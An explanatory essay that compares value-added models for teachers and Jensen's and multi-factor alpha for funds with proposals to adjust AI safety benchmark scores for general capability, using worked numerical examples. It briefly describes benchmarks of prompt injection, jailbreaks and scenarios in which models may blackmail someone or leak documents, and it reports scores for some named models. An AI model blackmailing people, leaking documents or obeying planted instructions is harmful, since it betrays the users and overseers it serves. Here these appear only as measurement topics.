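# Value-Added Models and Risk-Adjusted Returns as Precedents for Capability-Adjusted AI Safety Scores

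## How performance net of a baseline is computed

An adjusted score is measured performance minus the performance that some background quantity would predict. The best-known example is the value-added model (VAM) used in schools, which estimates a teacher's effect on test scores after controlling for pupils' earlier scores and other traits. A number of American school systems have used these estimates in staff evaluations. Investors similarly judge fund managers by alpha, the part of a fund's average return that its exposure to the market or other benchmark factors does not explain. More recently, some AI researchers have asked for safety results to be adjusted for a model's general capability.

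Raw scores draw a similar complaint in each field. A teacher whose students could already read well in September will probably post good results in June, regardless of the teaching. A fund of shares rises when the market rises, and so does an index tracker, for which nobody picks shares. Language models are tested on many benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule), some for general ability and some for safety. A model that has only become better at answering questions tends to score higher on many of the safety benchmarks too, even if its developer has done no safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title as the term for presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

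### The shared regression

The arithmetic is a straight line plus an error:

score = a + b × baseline + residual

The score is the raw result, such as a test mark, a monthly return or the share of safety tests a model passes. The baseline factor is the quantity whose influence the analyst wants to remove. It is students' prior achievement for teachers, the market return for funds and general capability for AI models. The slope, b, is how many extra points of score go with one extra point of baseline, on average, among the units compared. The intercept, a, is the predicted score when the baseline is zero. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score.

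Analysts usually choose a and b by least squares, which finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. The residuals then add up to zero, so an adjusted score measures a unit only relative to its panel. If every model's score rose by ten points, no residual would change. The method also guarantees that the residuals have no linear correlation with the baseline within the panel, so the lack of correlation is not evidence that the adjusted score is independent of capability. Each residual combines skill with luck, measurement error and every influence the analyst left out, and the calculation does not separate them.

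The three fields fit the line to different things. In schools the points are pupils, and in the two-step version described by Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, the analyst averages the residuals of a teacher's pupils to get the teacher's value added. In finance the points are usually months in the life of one fund, so the slope is the fund's beta and the unexplained average lands in the intercept, which is the alpha. For AI the points are models, and the residual itself is the capability-adjusted safety score. (Image-recognition researchers have a close relative, effective robustness, with accuracy on ordinary test images as the baseline.)

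Take five imaginary models, each with a capability score and a safety score out of 100.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Predicted safety | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 53 | 56 | −3 |
| B | 50 | 69 | 62 | +7 |
| C | 60 | 64 | 68 | −4 |
| D | 70 | 73 | 74 | −1 |
| E | 80 | 81 | 80 | +1 |

Least squares gives the line 32 + 0.6c, where c is capability. Model B has capability 50, so its predicted safety score is 32 + 30 = 62. It scored 69, seven points above the prediction, which is the best result after adjustment. E has the highest raw score, 81, but the line predicts 80 for a model that capable, so E is only one point above its prediction. A has the lowest raw score by eleven points but ranks above C after adjustment. Adjustment also narrows the gap between best and worst from 28 points to 11, because capability accounts for 83% of the variance in these safety scores.

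Subtracting capability from safety without fitting a slope would be simpler, but it would overcorrect here. It fixes b at 1, which Koedel and colleagues call a gain-score model in the school setting, while one point of capability comes with only 0.6 points of safety in this panel. Plain subtraction would lift A to second place and drop E to last.

### Reducing capability to one number

Schools can use students' test scores from the previous year as a baseline, and investors can use a stock index. General capability has no such obvious measure, so Ren and colleagues built one from twelve benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and a set of medical exam questions.

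They began with a table that had a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They normalised every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely scattered marks would not swamp the others, and then took the first principal component. If one pictures each model as a point in a space with twelve axes, one per benchmark, the first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most. A model's position along that direction is its capabilities score:

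capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Here B is the normalised table and PC₁ holds one weight per benchmark, so the score is a weighted sum of the model's normalised results. Across 26 chat models, the scores ran from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, in units that have meaning only within this panel. PC₁ captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results, and 78.3% in a separate run on base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

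A single capability number loses some information, though perhaps not much, and a single safety number would lose more. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that models' rankings agreed consistently across benchmarks for the same capability concept but not across benchmarks for the same safety concept. The study does not conclude from this that the safety tests are badly made, since a concept like safety may have several dimensions. But the finding does suggest that an analyst should adjust safety results one benchmark at a time.

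Ren and colleagues took each safety benchmark, flipped its scale where necessary so that higher meant safer, and computed its Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. Spearman correlation compares the models' rank orders and ignores the distances between their scores. In the five-model example, only B and C swap places between the capability order and the safety order, so the correlation is 0.9.

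The real safety benchmarks varied widely in their correlation with the capabilities score, and about half had a high correlation with it. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms, and 81% for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-admission tests, correlate with each other at 81.5%. The correlation was −67% for a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer, and −87.5% for the biosecurity part of WMDP, where knowledge useful for weapons lowers the score.

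The effect of adjustment depends on the sign and strength of the correlation between capability and safety score. On WMDP the fitted line slopes downward, so a very capable model with a very bad score can have a residual near zero, because it knows about as much dangerous biology as its capability would predict. Where the correlation is weak, adjustment changes little. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to unsafe behaviour when they act as agents, found its scores largely unrelated to LMArena ratings, which are based on users' votes between pairs of answers. On that test a model's residual would be close to its raw score minus the panel average.

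Researchers do not agree on which tests measure safety and which measure capability. The preprint of *Safetywashing* treats the same voting leaderboard as a test of alignment, meaning how well a model follows its operators' goals, and finds a 62% correlation with capability. It also counts GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a safety benchmark, because researchers use it to study how humans might supervise systems that know more than they do. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues list GPQA as a capability benchmark.

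Both versions stop at correlations. A correlation shows how closely the models as a group fit the line, but not which ones are above it. *Safetywashing* therefore evaluates benchmarks and does not give any model an adjusted score.

### Adjusting ranks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) goes further by computing residuals. It examines whether a developer could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by sending emails or running code. In R-Judge, a model labels stored records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

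The panel had up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 and 2025, with six from OpenAI and only one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere. Eighteen models had usable scores on all three of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, while AgentDojo covered only five. Each model ran once on each benchmark.

For the baseline, Wang and colleagues gave the models the same 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, standardised the two results and averaged them. They describe the composite as a measure of static knowledge and warn that it leaves out tool use and planning, which is a sizeable gap for a study of agents.

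The analysts then replaced scores with ranks. They ranked each model on the safety benchmark, the capability composite and an outside measure, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals). They regressed the safety ranks on the capability ranks and kept the residuals, then did the same with the outside measure's ranks and correlated the two sets of residuals. If the residuals are correlated, shared dependence on the capability composite is unlikely to explain the correlation.

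For the five imaginary models, regressing safety ranks on capability ranks leaves residuals of −0.2 for A, +0.9 for B, −1.0 for C, +0.1 for D and +0.2 for E. B still has the highest residual and C the lowest, but D has moved from just below the line to just above it. Using ranks keeps one extreme score from distorting the line, but it discards the size of the gaps between scores. The eleven-point safety gap between A and C now counts the same as the four-point gap between B and D.

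Among 19 models, AgentHarm and the jailbreak test still correlated at +0.72 after adjustment. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues interpret the correlation as agreement between two tests of the same thing and do not call it evidence of general safety. The capability composite correlated at +0.60 with success on simulated retail-service tasks. Once the composite was accounted for, none of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm had a detectable association with success on those tasks, though quite a large association could go undetected in a panel this small.

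A July 2026 extension brought the panel to 41 models from 12 developers, but it covered only the knowledge tests, the jailbreak test and a set of fictional scenarios in which a model has the chance to blackmail someone or leak documents. The results give some idea of how much residuals can vary. Three models had nearly the same capability composite, but their scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks were 0.99 (OpenAI's o3-mini), 0.70 (xAI's Grok 4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek-V3).

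The paper advises people who use such benchmarks to "adjust for a measured capability composite and say what it omits". However, it uses its residuals only to compute correlations and does not report an adjusted score for any model.

### A dashboard that counts capability as a hazard

Capability can also enter a safety score in a different way. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard released in September 2026. It groups 19 benchmarks under the four systemic risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: mass-casualty weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Academics and an organisation named EuroSafeAI, rather than an EU body, built the index.

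For each of 18 models the dashboard combines a safety score s with a capability score c, which comes from an outside composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user sets the weight w with a slider. At w = 0, the result is the safety score alone. At w = 1, the result is 100 − c, so the least capable model ranks first whatever its safety score. In between, the result is a weighted geometric mean of the safety score and 100 − c. The next table applies the formula to the five imaginary models with the slider in the middle.

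| Model | Raw safety | Residual | Rank residual | Dashboard score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | −3 | −0.2 | 56.4 |
| B | 69 | +7 | +0.9 | 58.7 |
| C | 64 | −4 | −1.0 | 50.6 |
| D | 73 | −1 | +0.1 | 46.8 |
| E | 81 | +1 | +0.2 | 40.2 |

B comes first again, but the rest of the ranking differs. E, which sits slightly above the regression line, falls to last place, and A, three points below the line, comes second. A small move of the slider is enough to change the ranking, since B overtakes E at a weight of about 0.15.

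Under both the regression and the dashboard, a model loses points if its capability rises while its safety stays the same. In the regression, the size of the deduction is estimated from the panel, here 0.6 points per point of capability, so a model that moves up along the line neither gains nor loses. On the dashboard, the user chooses the size of the deduction. If a model moved along that same line from capability 40 to capability 80, its dashboard score at w = 0.5 would drop from 58 to 40, despite a 24-point improvement in safety.

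Emmerson and colleagues do this because they want users to see that risk depends on what a model can do as well as on how it behaves. They count capability as part of the danger, whereas an analyst who reports a residual treats it as an unearned advantage. The two are answering different questions, and no setting of the slider makes the dashboard score a residual. Adding a sixth model would also leave the other five dashboard scores unchanged, but in the regression it would shift the line and every residual with it.

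### Teachers, funds and models side by side

| | Teachers | Fund managers | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is judged | A teacher, through pupils' test scores | A manager, through a fund's returns | A model, and through it the developer |
| Baseline factor | Pupils' prior achievement | Market return, sometimes with other factors | General capability |
| Who controls it | Pupils, families and earlier teachers | Nobody controls the market; the manager chooses the exposure to it | The developer |
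| How many units exist | Over three million in US public schools, of whom only some teach tested subjects and grades | Several thousand US mutual funds | Dozens in the research panels: 18 for Emmerson and colleagues, 22 and later 41 for Wang and colleagues |
| How often each is observed | Once a year, through a class of pupils | Daily or monthly, often for years | Often a single run per benchmark |

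Koedel and colleagues note that most American testing regimes test pupils annually only in mathematics and reading, and only from grade 3 to grade 8. A state can still fit its line to a very large number of pupils, and ten years of monthly returns give a fund 120 data points. A line fitted to 20 or 40 AI models has far fewer points, and many of those are related models from the same developer.

The row on control probably matters most. A teacher receives a class whose scores from last year are already on file. A fund manager can take on more market risk but cannot make the market rise. An AI developer produces both the baseline and the score in the same training process and can change either.

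As of December 2026, no laboratory or public body is known to have produced a residual safety score. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) comes closest in form. It regresses models' GPQA Diamond scores on their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of autonomous coding, and averages the residuals by laboratory. A positive average means that a laboratory's models tend to reason better than their coding scores predict. Both benchmarks measure capability, so the average provides no information about safety.

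Organisations that report on safety tend to report capability alongside it or leave capability out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies largely on their safety practices and governance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks capabilities and the state of safeguards. The European Commission's external study *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes a "dual-trigger" framework, in which regulators would consider capability thresholds and safety benchmarks together.

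The Center for AI Safety, the institute behind *Safetywashing*, publishes a Risk Index that is not adjusted for capability. The index, announced in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, is the plain average of six tests, and capability is ranked separately. This partly fits the advice in *Safetywashing*, which recommended choosing safety tests that do not correlate with capability. Two of the six, a measure of overconfidence and the text-game benchmark Machiavelli, resemble tests for which the paper found weak or negative correlations with capability.

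## The view that adjusted scores isolate a real contribution

Supporters of adjusted scores hold that once an analyst removes the predictable part of a result, most of what remains is the work of the teacher, manager or developer under review. This is a strong claim, because the remainder also includes luck and whatever the analyst failed to measure. Education researchers have tested it most directly, in studies of value-added models, which came out of agricultural statistics.

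### Pupils as their own controls

In 1982 William Sanders, a statistician at the University of Tennessee, read a newspaper article giving several statistical reasons why nobody could judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. The state's governor was planning to identify the best teachers and pay them more. *He's Got Your Number* (Hill, 2000) recounts how Sanders and a colleague, Robert McLean, wrote to the governor's office offering a method that a Cornell animal breeder had developed. Breeders had a similar problem. A bull's daughters live on different farms and eat different feed, and the breeder wants to know how much of their milk yield comes from the bull.

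Sanders and McLean tried the method on three years of scores from Knox County. They found measurable differences between teachers that tended to be consistent from year to year and agreed closely with supervisors' opinions. They also found that pupils' gains did not depend on how able or advanced the pupils were at the start, so a teacher with a weak class was as likely to score high as a teacher with a strong one. The Tennessee legislature wrote the system into its Education Improvement Act, which took effect in July 1992. Chalkbeat's *William Sanders, pioneer of controversial value-added model for judging teachers, dies* lists North Carolina, Ohio and Pennsylvania among the places that later emulated it.

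Sanders and Horn (1994), in *The Tennessee Value-Added Assessment System (TVAAS)*, assume that society can expect schools to offer every pupil the chance to progress, whatever the pupil's starting level. Tennessee therefore expected each school and district to match the national average gain, whether its scores were above or below the national average.

Sanders and Horn reject plain class averages as "seriously biased", because schools seldom assign pupils to teachers at random. They think it hopeless to expect any school system to record every other influence on every child's learning so that it can be subtracted. An earlier team had counted 44 such influences in a single system. Sanders and Horn instead use each child's own record, so that each pupil serves as his or her own "control". A pupil who has supportive parents this year probably had them last year too, and last year's score already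 reflects their support.

Their model, in matrix form, is

y = XB + ZU + e

where y holds all the pupils' scores in every subject and grade, XB covers influences with fixed effects, ZU covers the effects of the teachers, and e is the error. Sanders and Horn treat the teacher effects as random draws from a common distribution, which pulls estimates that rest on little data towards the average.

Hill describes a school, Moore Elementary in Franklin, Tennessee, whose pupils scored above state and national norms in every subject. The staff had looked only at these raw scores and assumed that they must be doing something right, but the school's value-added scores were consistently below target. The teachers concluded that they had been giving most of their attention to the neediest children, while some pupils at the 99th percentile were learning less in a year than they should have been. A test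 too easy to measure the progress of the best pupils would produce the same pattern, though Sanders and Horn held that Tennessee's test had an adequate ceiling.

### From pupils' residuals to a teacher's score

Economists have mostly used a regression with the prior score among the controls. The standard form, as Koedel and colleagues write it with slightly different symbols, is

yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂Xᵢₜ + β₃Sᵢₜ + γⱼ + εᵢₜ

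Here yᵢₜ is the score of pupil i in year t, and yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is that pupil's score a year earlier. X is the pupil's traits, such as sex, race, eligibility for free school meals and special-education status. S is the traits of the class and school, which are often averages of the pupils' traits. The value added of teacher j is γⱼ, and ε is the error. The coefficient on the prior score, β₁, is typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

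Most of the adjustment comes from the pupil's prior score. It reflects the family, earlier teachers and to some extent the pupil's ability, so one number can stand in for a history that no school could collect. Koedel and colleagues call this a rough approximation. They also report that common versions of the equation don't meet the conditions needed to derive it from a formal theory of how achievement accumulates. They argue that a measure can be informative anyway, and that only evidence about its accuracy can settle whether it is.

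Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, provided the best-known evidence of this kind. They used a large American urban school district's records from 1989 to 2009, which included about 18 million test scores from 2.5 million children in grades 3 to 8. They rescaled each test to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so all their results are in standard deviations of pupils' scores.

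They controlled for the pupil's previous scores in mathematics and English, each with squared and cubed terms so that the relationship can curve. They also controlled for ethnicity, sex, age, the previous year's absences and suspensions, special-education status, limited English and whether the pupil had repeated a grade. For the class and the school grade, they added averages of the prior scores and other traits, along with class size and whether the class was honours or remedial.

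The estimation has three steps:

1. **Predict each pupil's score from the controls and take the residual.** Chetty and colleagues estimate the coefficients by comparing pupils who had the same teacher. If they compared pupils across teachers, and the best teachers tended to get high-scoring classes, the regression would attribute some of the good teaching to the pupils' prior scores.
2. **Average the residuals over the class.** Suppose a class had only three pupils, with predicted scores of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.7. If they actually score −0.3, 0.1 and 0.8, their residuals are 0.2, 0 and 0.1, and the class average is 0.1.
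3. **Forecast the teacher's effect in a given year from the averages in that teacher's other years.** The forecast is a weighted sum, with the weights that best predict one class's average from the others. Leaving out the year in question keeps a lucky class from predicting itself.

A pupil's residual combines the teacher's effect, a shock to the whole class (such as a flu outbreak in test week) and variation specific to the pupil. Averaging over 25 pupils in the second step reduces the pupil-specific variation considerably but leaves the class shock unchanged, so the third step needs several years of classes.

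### Forecast unbiasedness

A forecast built this way could predict next year's scores accurately and still be wrong about teaching. If the same teacher always gets the children with the most ambitious parents, and the controls don't account for that ambition, the teacher's classes will score above their predictions every year because of the parents rather than the teaching.

Chetty and colleagues therefore define bias through an imaginary experiment in which a school assigns pupils to teachers by lottery. Let λ be the average rise in pupils' scores for each one-point rise in their teacher's forecast. The forecast bias is

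B = 1 − λ

and the forecasts are unbiased when B is zero. Take two teachers whose forecasts differ by 0.2. If B is zero, then on average the pupils who draw the higher-rated teacher will finish 0.2 ahead of those who draw the other. If B is 0.4, they will finish only 0.12 ahead, and the other 0.08 came from the kinds of pupils the teachers used to get.

Under this definition, principals can assign the strongest pupils to certain teachers every year without causing bias, so long as the controls capture what made those pupils strong. The definition also concerns averages, so forecasts can be unbiased overall while overrating some teachers and underrating others. Chetty and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the individual errors would have to offset one another exactly. Unbiased forecasts can also be imprecise. Multiplying any set of forecasts by 1 − B removes the bias by construction,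 but doesn't make them any better at telling teachers apart.

Chetty and colleagues had no lottery, so they estimated B from how a grade's scores changed when teachers joined or left it. With the full set of controls, the estimate was 2.6%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was about 5% when they controlled only for pupils' own earlier scores, and over 40% in models that left out earlier scores.

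The last two figures are probably the best evidence that adjustment is worth doing. A single control, which nearly every school system already has on file, removes most of the distortion in the unadjusted comparison, and the many other controls make little further difference.

The same data give an estimate of how much teachers differ. The standard deviation of teachers' effects is 0.163 in mathematics and 0.124 in English in elementary school, and 0.134 and 0.098 in middle school. If scores follow a bell curve, a year with an elementary mathematics teacher one standard deviation above average would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. That is a noticeable gain for one year, and a companion paper by the same researchers links value added to pupils' adult earnings. But differences between elementary teachers account for less than 3% of the variance in pupils' mathematics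 scores, and an effect that small is easy to miss in a class average that also reflects who enrolled.

### Jensen's alpha

Investors face an easier version of the same problem because their baseline, unlike a class's prior achievement, is something they can buy, in the form of an index fund. A manager who charges for picking shares should deliver something that the index fund does not.

Michael Jensen turned this idea into a measure in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945–1964* (1968). Jensen began with the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), which William Sharpe and John Lintner had published a few years earlier. In the CAPM, investors can diversify away the risks peculiar to individual companies, so the market rewards them only for the risk that remains. The expected return on a fund is then

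E(R) − Rf = β × [E(Rm) − Rf]

R is the fund's return and Rm is the return on the whole market. Rf is the risk-free rate, usually the return on short-term government bills. E( ) means the expected value. Beta (β) is the covariance of the fund's return with the market's, divided by the variance of the market's return. A fund with a beta of 1.2 tends to move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market.

Expected returns are not observable, so Jensen needed a version for actual ones. The market's actual return is its expected return plus a surprise, π. The fund's actual return is its own expected return, plus its share of the market's surprise, plus a surprise of its own, e:

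Rm = E(Rm) + π

R = E(R) + βπ + e

When these are substituted into the CAPM equation, π cancels, leaving

R − Rf = β(Rm − Rf) + e

For a manager with no special skill, e averages zero over time. A manager who regularly finds underpriced shares will have surprises that are positive on average, and an equation without an intercept has no place to put them. Jensen added one:

R − Rf = α + β(Rm − Rf) + u

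The intercept, α, is Jensen's alpha, and u is an error that averages zero.

Suppose that over ten years government bills return 3% a year on average, the market returns 9% and a fund with a beta of 1.2 returns 11%. The fund has beaten the market by two percentage points a year, but the CAPM predicts 3 + 1.2 × (9 − 3) = 10.2% for a fund with that much exposure, so its alpha is only 0.8 percentage points. An investor could have earned the same 10.2% alone by borrowing 20 cents at the bill rate for each dollar of savings and putting the whole $1.20 into an index fund (1.2 × 9 − 0.2 × 3), so the manager added only the remaining 0.8 points.

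Jensen applied the measure to 115 mutual funds. Their average beta was about 0.84, so they carried less market risk than the index, and a raw comparison in a rising market would have been unfair to them. Even after adjustment for risk, the funds earned about 1.1% a year less, net of expenses, than expected, and 76 of the 115 had negative alphas. With expenses added back, the average alpha was still slightly below zero.

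Supporters of the view that adjusted scores isolate a real contribution count the fact that this measure finds so little skill as a point in their favour. Most of these funds made money for their investors over two decades, and anyone looking at the raw returns would have credited the managers with the gains.

*Performance Measurement and Evaluation* (Lehmann and Timmermann, 2007) generalizes this reasoning. It treats a mutual fund as one more asset available to investors, and active management adds value only if investors could not have built something as good from the existing assets. The paper cites Zhiwu Chen and Peter Knez, whose conditions for a sound performance measure include that it be zero for any portfolio an investor could copy passively using only public information.

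### More factors

Alpha fails Chen and Knez's condition when the market is the only factor. By the early 1990s, researchers had found that small companies' shares had returned more on average than the CAPM predicted, and so had "value" shares, whose companies have a high accounting (book) value relative to their market price. A manager could therefore earn a positive alpha by following a published rule for buying such shares.

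*Common Risk Factors in the Returns on Stocks and Bonds* (1993) included size and book-to-market value as factors alongside the market. Fama and French (1996), in *Multifactor Explanations of Asset Pricing Anomalies*, write the resulting three-factor regression as

R − Rf = α + b(Rm − Rf) + s·SMB + h·HML + e

To build the new factors, they split American shares each June into small and big companies, and separately into low, medium and high book-to-market groups, which gives six portfolios. SMB ("small minus big") is the average monthly return of the three small portfolios minus that of the three big ones. HML ("high minus low") is the average monthly return of the two high book-to-market portfolios minus that of the two low ones. The slopes s and h show how much a fund's returns behave like those of small shares and value shares, respectively.

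Fama and French tested the equation on portfolios that involve no stock-picking and so should have alphas of zero. They sorted shares mechanically into 25 groups by size and book-to-market value and followed them for 366 months. The average alpha, ignoring signs, was 0.093% a month, but a formal test rejected the hypothesis that all 25 were zero. The smallest companies with the lowest book-to-market values had an alpha of −0.45% a month. The model also completely failed to explain momentum, the tendency of shares that have done well over the past year to keep doing well for a while.

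*On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) added momentum as a fourth factor. This factor ranks shares by their returns over eleven months, ending one month earlier, and subtracts the return on the bottom 30% from the return on the top 30%. On 27 portfolios that followed mechanical rules, the average error was 0.35% a month with the CAPM, 0.31% with three factors and 0.14% with four.

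The extra factors can change the verdict on the fund in the example above. From 1963 to 1993, by Carhart's figures, the size factor returned about 3.5% a year and the momentum factor about 10%. Suppose the fund's beta is still 1.2, and its slopes are 0.2 on size, zero on book-to-market value and 0.1 on momentum. Its tilt towards shares in small companies then accounts for 0.7 percentage points of its return, and its tilt towards recent winners for another 1.0. Subtracting both lowers its alpha from 0.8% to −0.9%.

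Carhart found the same pattern in actual funds. The data covered 1,892 American share funds from 1962 to 1993, including the roughly one third that had closed by the end. Leaving those out would have inflated the averages. Each January, Carhart sorted the funds into ten groups by their return over the previous year and then followed them for another year. The top group had a CAPM alpha of about 2.6% a year, which looks like lasting skill. It beat the bottom group by 0.67 percentage points a month, but momentum alone accounted for 0.31 points of that gap. The four factors together left 0.28 points unexplained, and most of that came from the bottom group's exceptionally poor returns.

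Carhart concluded that the winning funds mostly just happened to hold more of the previous year's winning shares. Supporters of multi-factor alpha see this as the reason for adding factors, since each one removes another return that an investor could get by following a rule. Momentum fits this reasoning less well, because Carhart also found that trading costs consumed the gains of funds that appeared to pursue it deliberately. An investor therefore could not have bought the momentum factor at the cost assumed in the regression.

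### Safety scores that rise with scale

AI developers can raise a model's general capability by using more computing power in training, and many safety scores rise with capability. Ren and colleagues correlated each safety benchmark with the capabilities score and also with the computation used to train the models, which they could estimate for 21 of their 26 chat models. In every row of the table, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

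| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Whether answers in longer conversations suit human preferences | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
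| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

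Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low. As an example of a high one, they note that their twelve capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. A stricter comparison is how well those benchmarks correlate with the capabilities score itself, since a single test usually correlates better with a composite than with another single test. The capabilities score captures 70.8% of the benchmarks' variance, which implies a typical correlation of about 84%. ETHICS correlates with the score at 82.2%, almost as strongly as a typical capability benchmark.

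The column for training computation shows the same pattern, which makes it harder to dismiss as a quirk of comparing tests with other tests. Computation is an input to training, and it predicts the ETHICS and TruthfulQA results about as well as the capabilities score does. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since.

Ren and colleagues also give an example in which someone can separate capability from safety exactly. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. It splits into two parts:

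Brier score = calibration error + refinement

If p is the share of correct answers at confidence c, the calibration error is the average of (p − c)² and the refinement is the average of p(1 − p). For a model that is right more than half the time, the refinement falls as accuracy rises, regardless of the model's stated confidence.

A weak model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A stronger model that is always 95% confident but right only 85% of the time has a Brier score of 0.01 + 0.1275, or about 0.14, so the overconfident model scores better. Across the chat models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5%. When Ren and colleagues used the calibration error alone (in square-root form), the correlation fell to 20.1%. Calibration error therefore does seem to be a distinct property that a developer could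 work on.

Most safety properties have no such formula, and it is easier to report the more favorable number. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, has two sets of questions. In the ambiguous set, the passage does not contain the answer, so a model that names someone is probably relying on a stereotype. In the other set, which the test's designers included to check reading comprehension, the passage contains the answer. Scores on the ambiguous set have a −37.3% correlation with capability, compared with 76.8% for the comprehension set. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind has nonetheless presented results on the comprehension set as evidence of safety.

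They want developers to report "differential safety progress", meaning improvement in a model's safety relative to its general capabilities. For the five imaginary models, the line predicts a safety score of 32 + 0.6 × capability. Suppose a developer's next model moves from 50 to 70 on capability and from 62 to 76 on safety. The developer can truthfully announce a 14-point gain in safety, but the line predicts a 12-point gain for any model whose capability rises by 20, so only two points are differential progress.

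Adjusting scores is partly about assigning credit and partly about deciding where to put research effort. If a safety property reliably improves as models grow, it will probably improve without specialists, who can then work on problems that scale doesn't affect or makes worse. The other 12 points still matter, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users whatever the cause. The argument for adjustment is only that nobody should present those points as the product of safety research.

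When safety scores fall as capability rises, raw scores understate the safety work done on strong models. A weak model can do well on WMDP just because it knows little about anything. Removing hazardous biology from a strong model while keeping the rest of its knowledge is harder, and that model may still score below a much smaller one that nobody tried to make safe. Adjustment would put the strong model well above the score its capability predicts. But a model with a residual near zero can still be dangerous, so readers need the raw score too.

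### What the raw score rewards

Few supporters claim that adjustment is perfect. Sanders conceded to Hill that no one can measure everything important that a teacher does, but thought this was a poor reason not to measure what one can. Supporters in all three fields argue that people will rank teachers, funds and AI models anyway, and that adjusted scores are a better basis for this than the raw scores people would often use.

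*The Little-Known Statistician Who Taught Us to Measure Teachers* (Carey, 2017) gives the example of a mediocre teacher whose scores rise with a class of geniuses. In the district Chetty and colleagues studied, eighth-grade scores were 0.065 standard deviations higher for each extra $10,000 of parental income. On that basis, two middle-school classes would differ as much in raw scores from a gap of just $18,000 or so in parents' average income as from having teachers a full standard deviation apart in quality. Yet the researchers attribute only about 4% of the relationship between family income and eighth-grade scores to differences in teacher quality.

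Raw scores also let people improve their standing without doing better work. A teacher can move to a school in a richer neighbourhood, a fund manager can buy riskier shares and wait for the market to rise, and an AI developer can train a larger model, which it was probably planning to do anyway. An adjusted score with a good baseline would hardly change in any of these cases.

The comparison is most convincing for teachers, because Chetty and colleagues measured the bias both with and without earlier scores. For funds, it depends on investors being able to buy the market return cheaply. The evidence for AI is thinner. Ren and colleagues show that many raw safety scores largely follow capability, which is a good reason to distrust those scores but doesn't show that the residuals measure safety. An equivalent of forecast unbiasedness would require models with higher residuals to also behave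 better, by the predicted amount, in settings not used to produce the score. No such test seems to exist yet. The nearest result is probably the adjusted correlation that Wang and colleagues found between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, but those two measure much the same thing.

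## The case against adjusting scores after the fact

Even if raw scores mislead, there are two objections to correcting them with a regression. One is that a residual contains everything the analyst left out, so calling it teaching, skill or safety is an interpretation and not a measurement. Ren and colleagues, who want developers to report safety progress relative to capability, raise the other. They doubt that people will keep applying an optional correction, so they would rather build it into the test.

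### What else is in the residual

An analyst who calls a residual "safety work" assumes that luck and every unmeasured influence are small. Regressing safety on capability also removes from the residuals any safety work that rises in proportion to capability. If every developer worked harder on its stronger models, in exact proportion to their capability, that work would make the regression line steeper and would not appear in the residuals.

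Image-recognition research offers an example of a residual with more than one plausible explanation. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, studied classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted a line to 78 standard models, predicting accuracy on photographs collected in a different way from accuracy on the usual test set. A model's effective robustness is its residual:

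effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy predicted from the usual test

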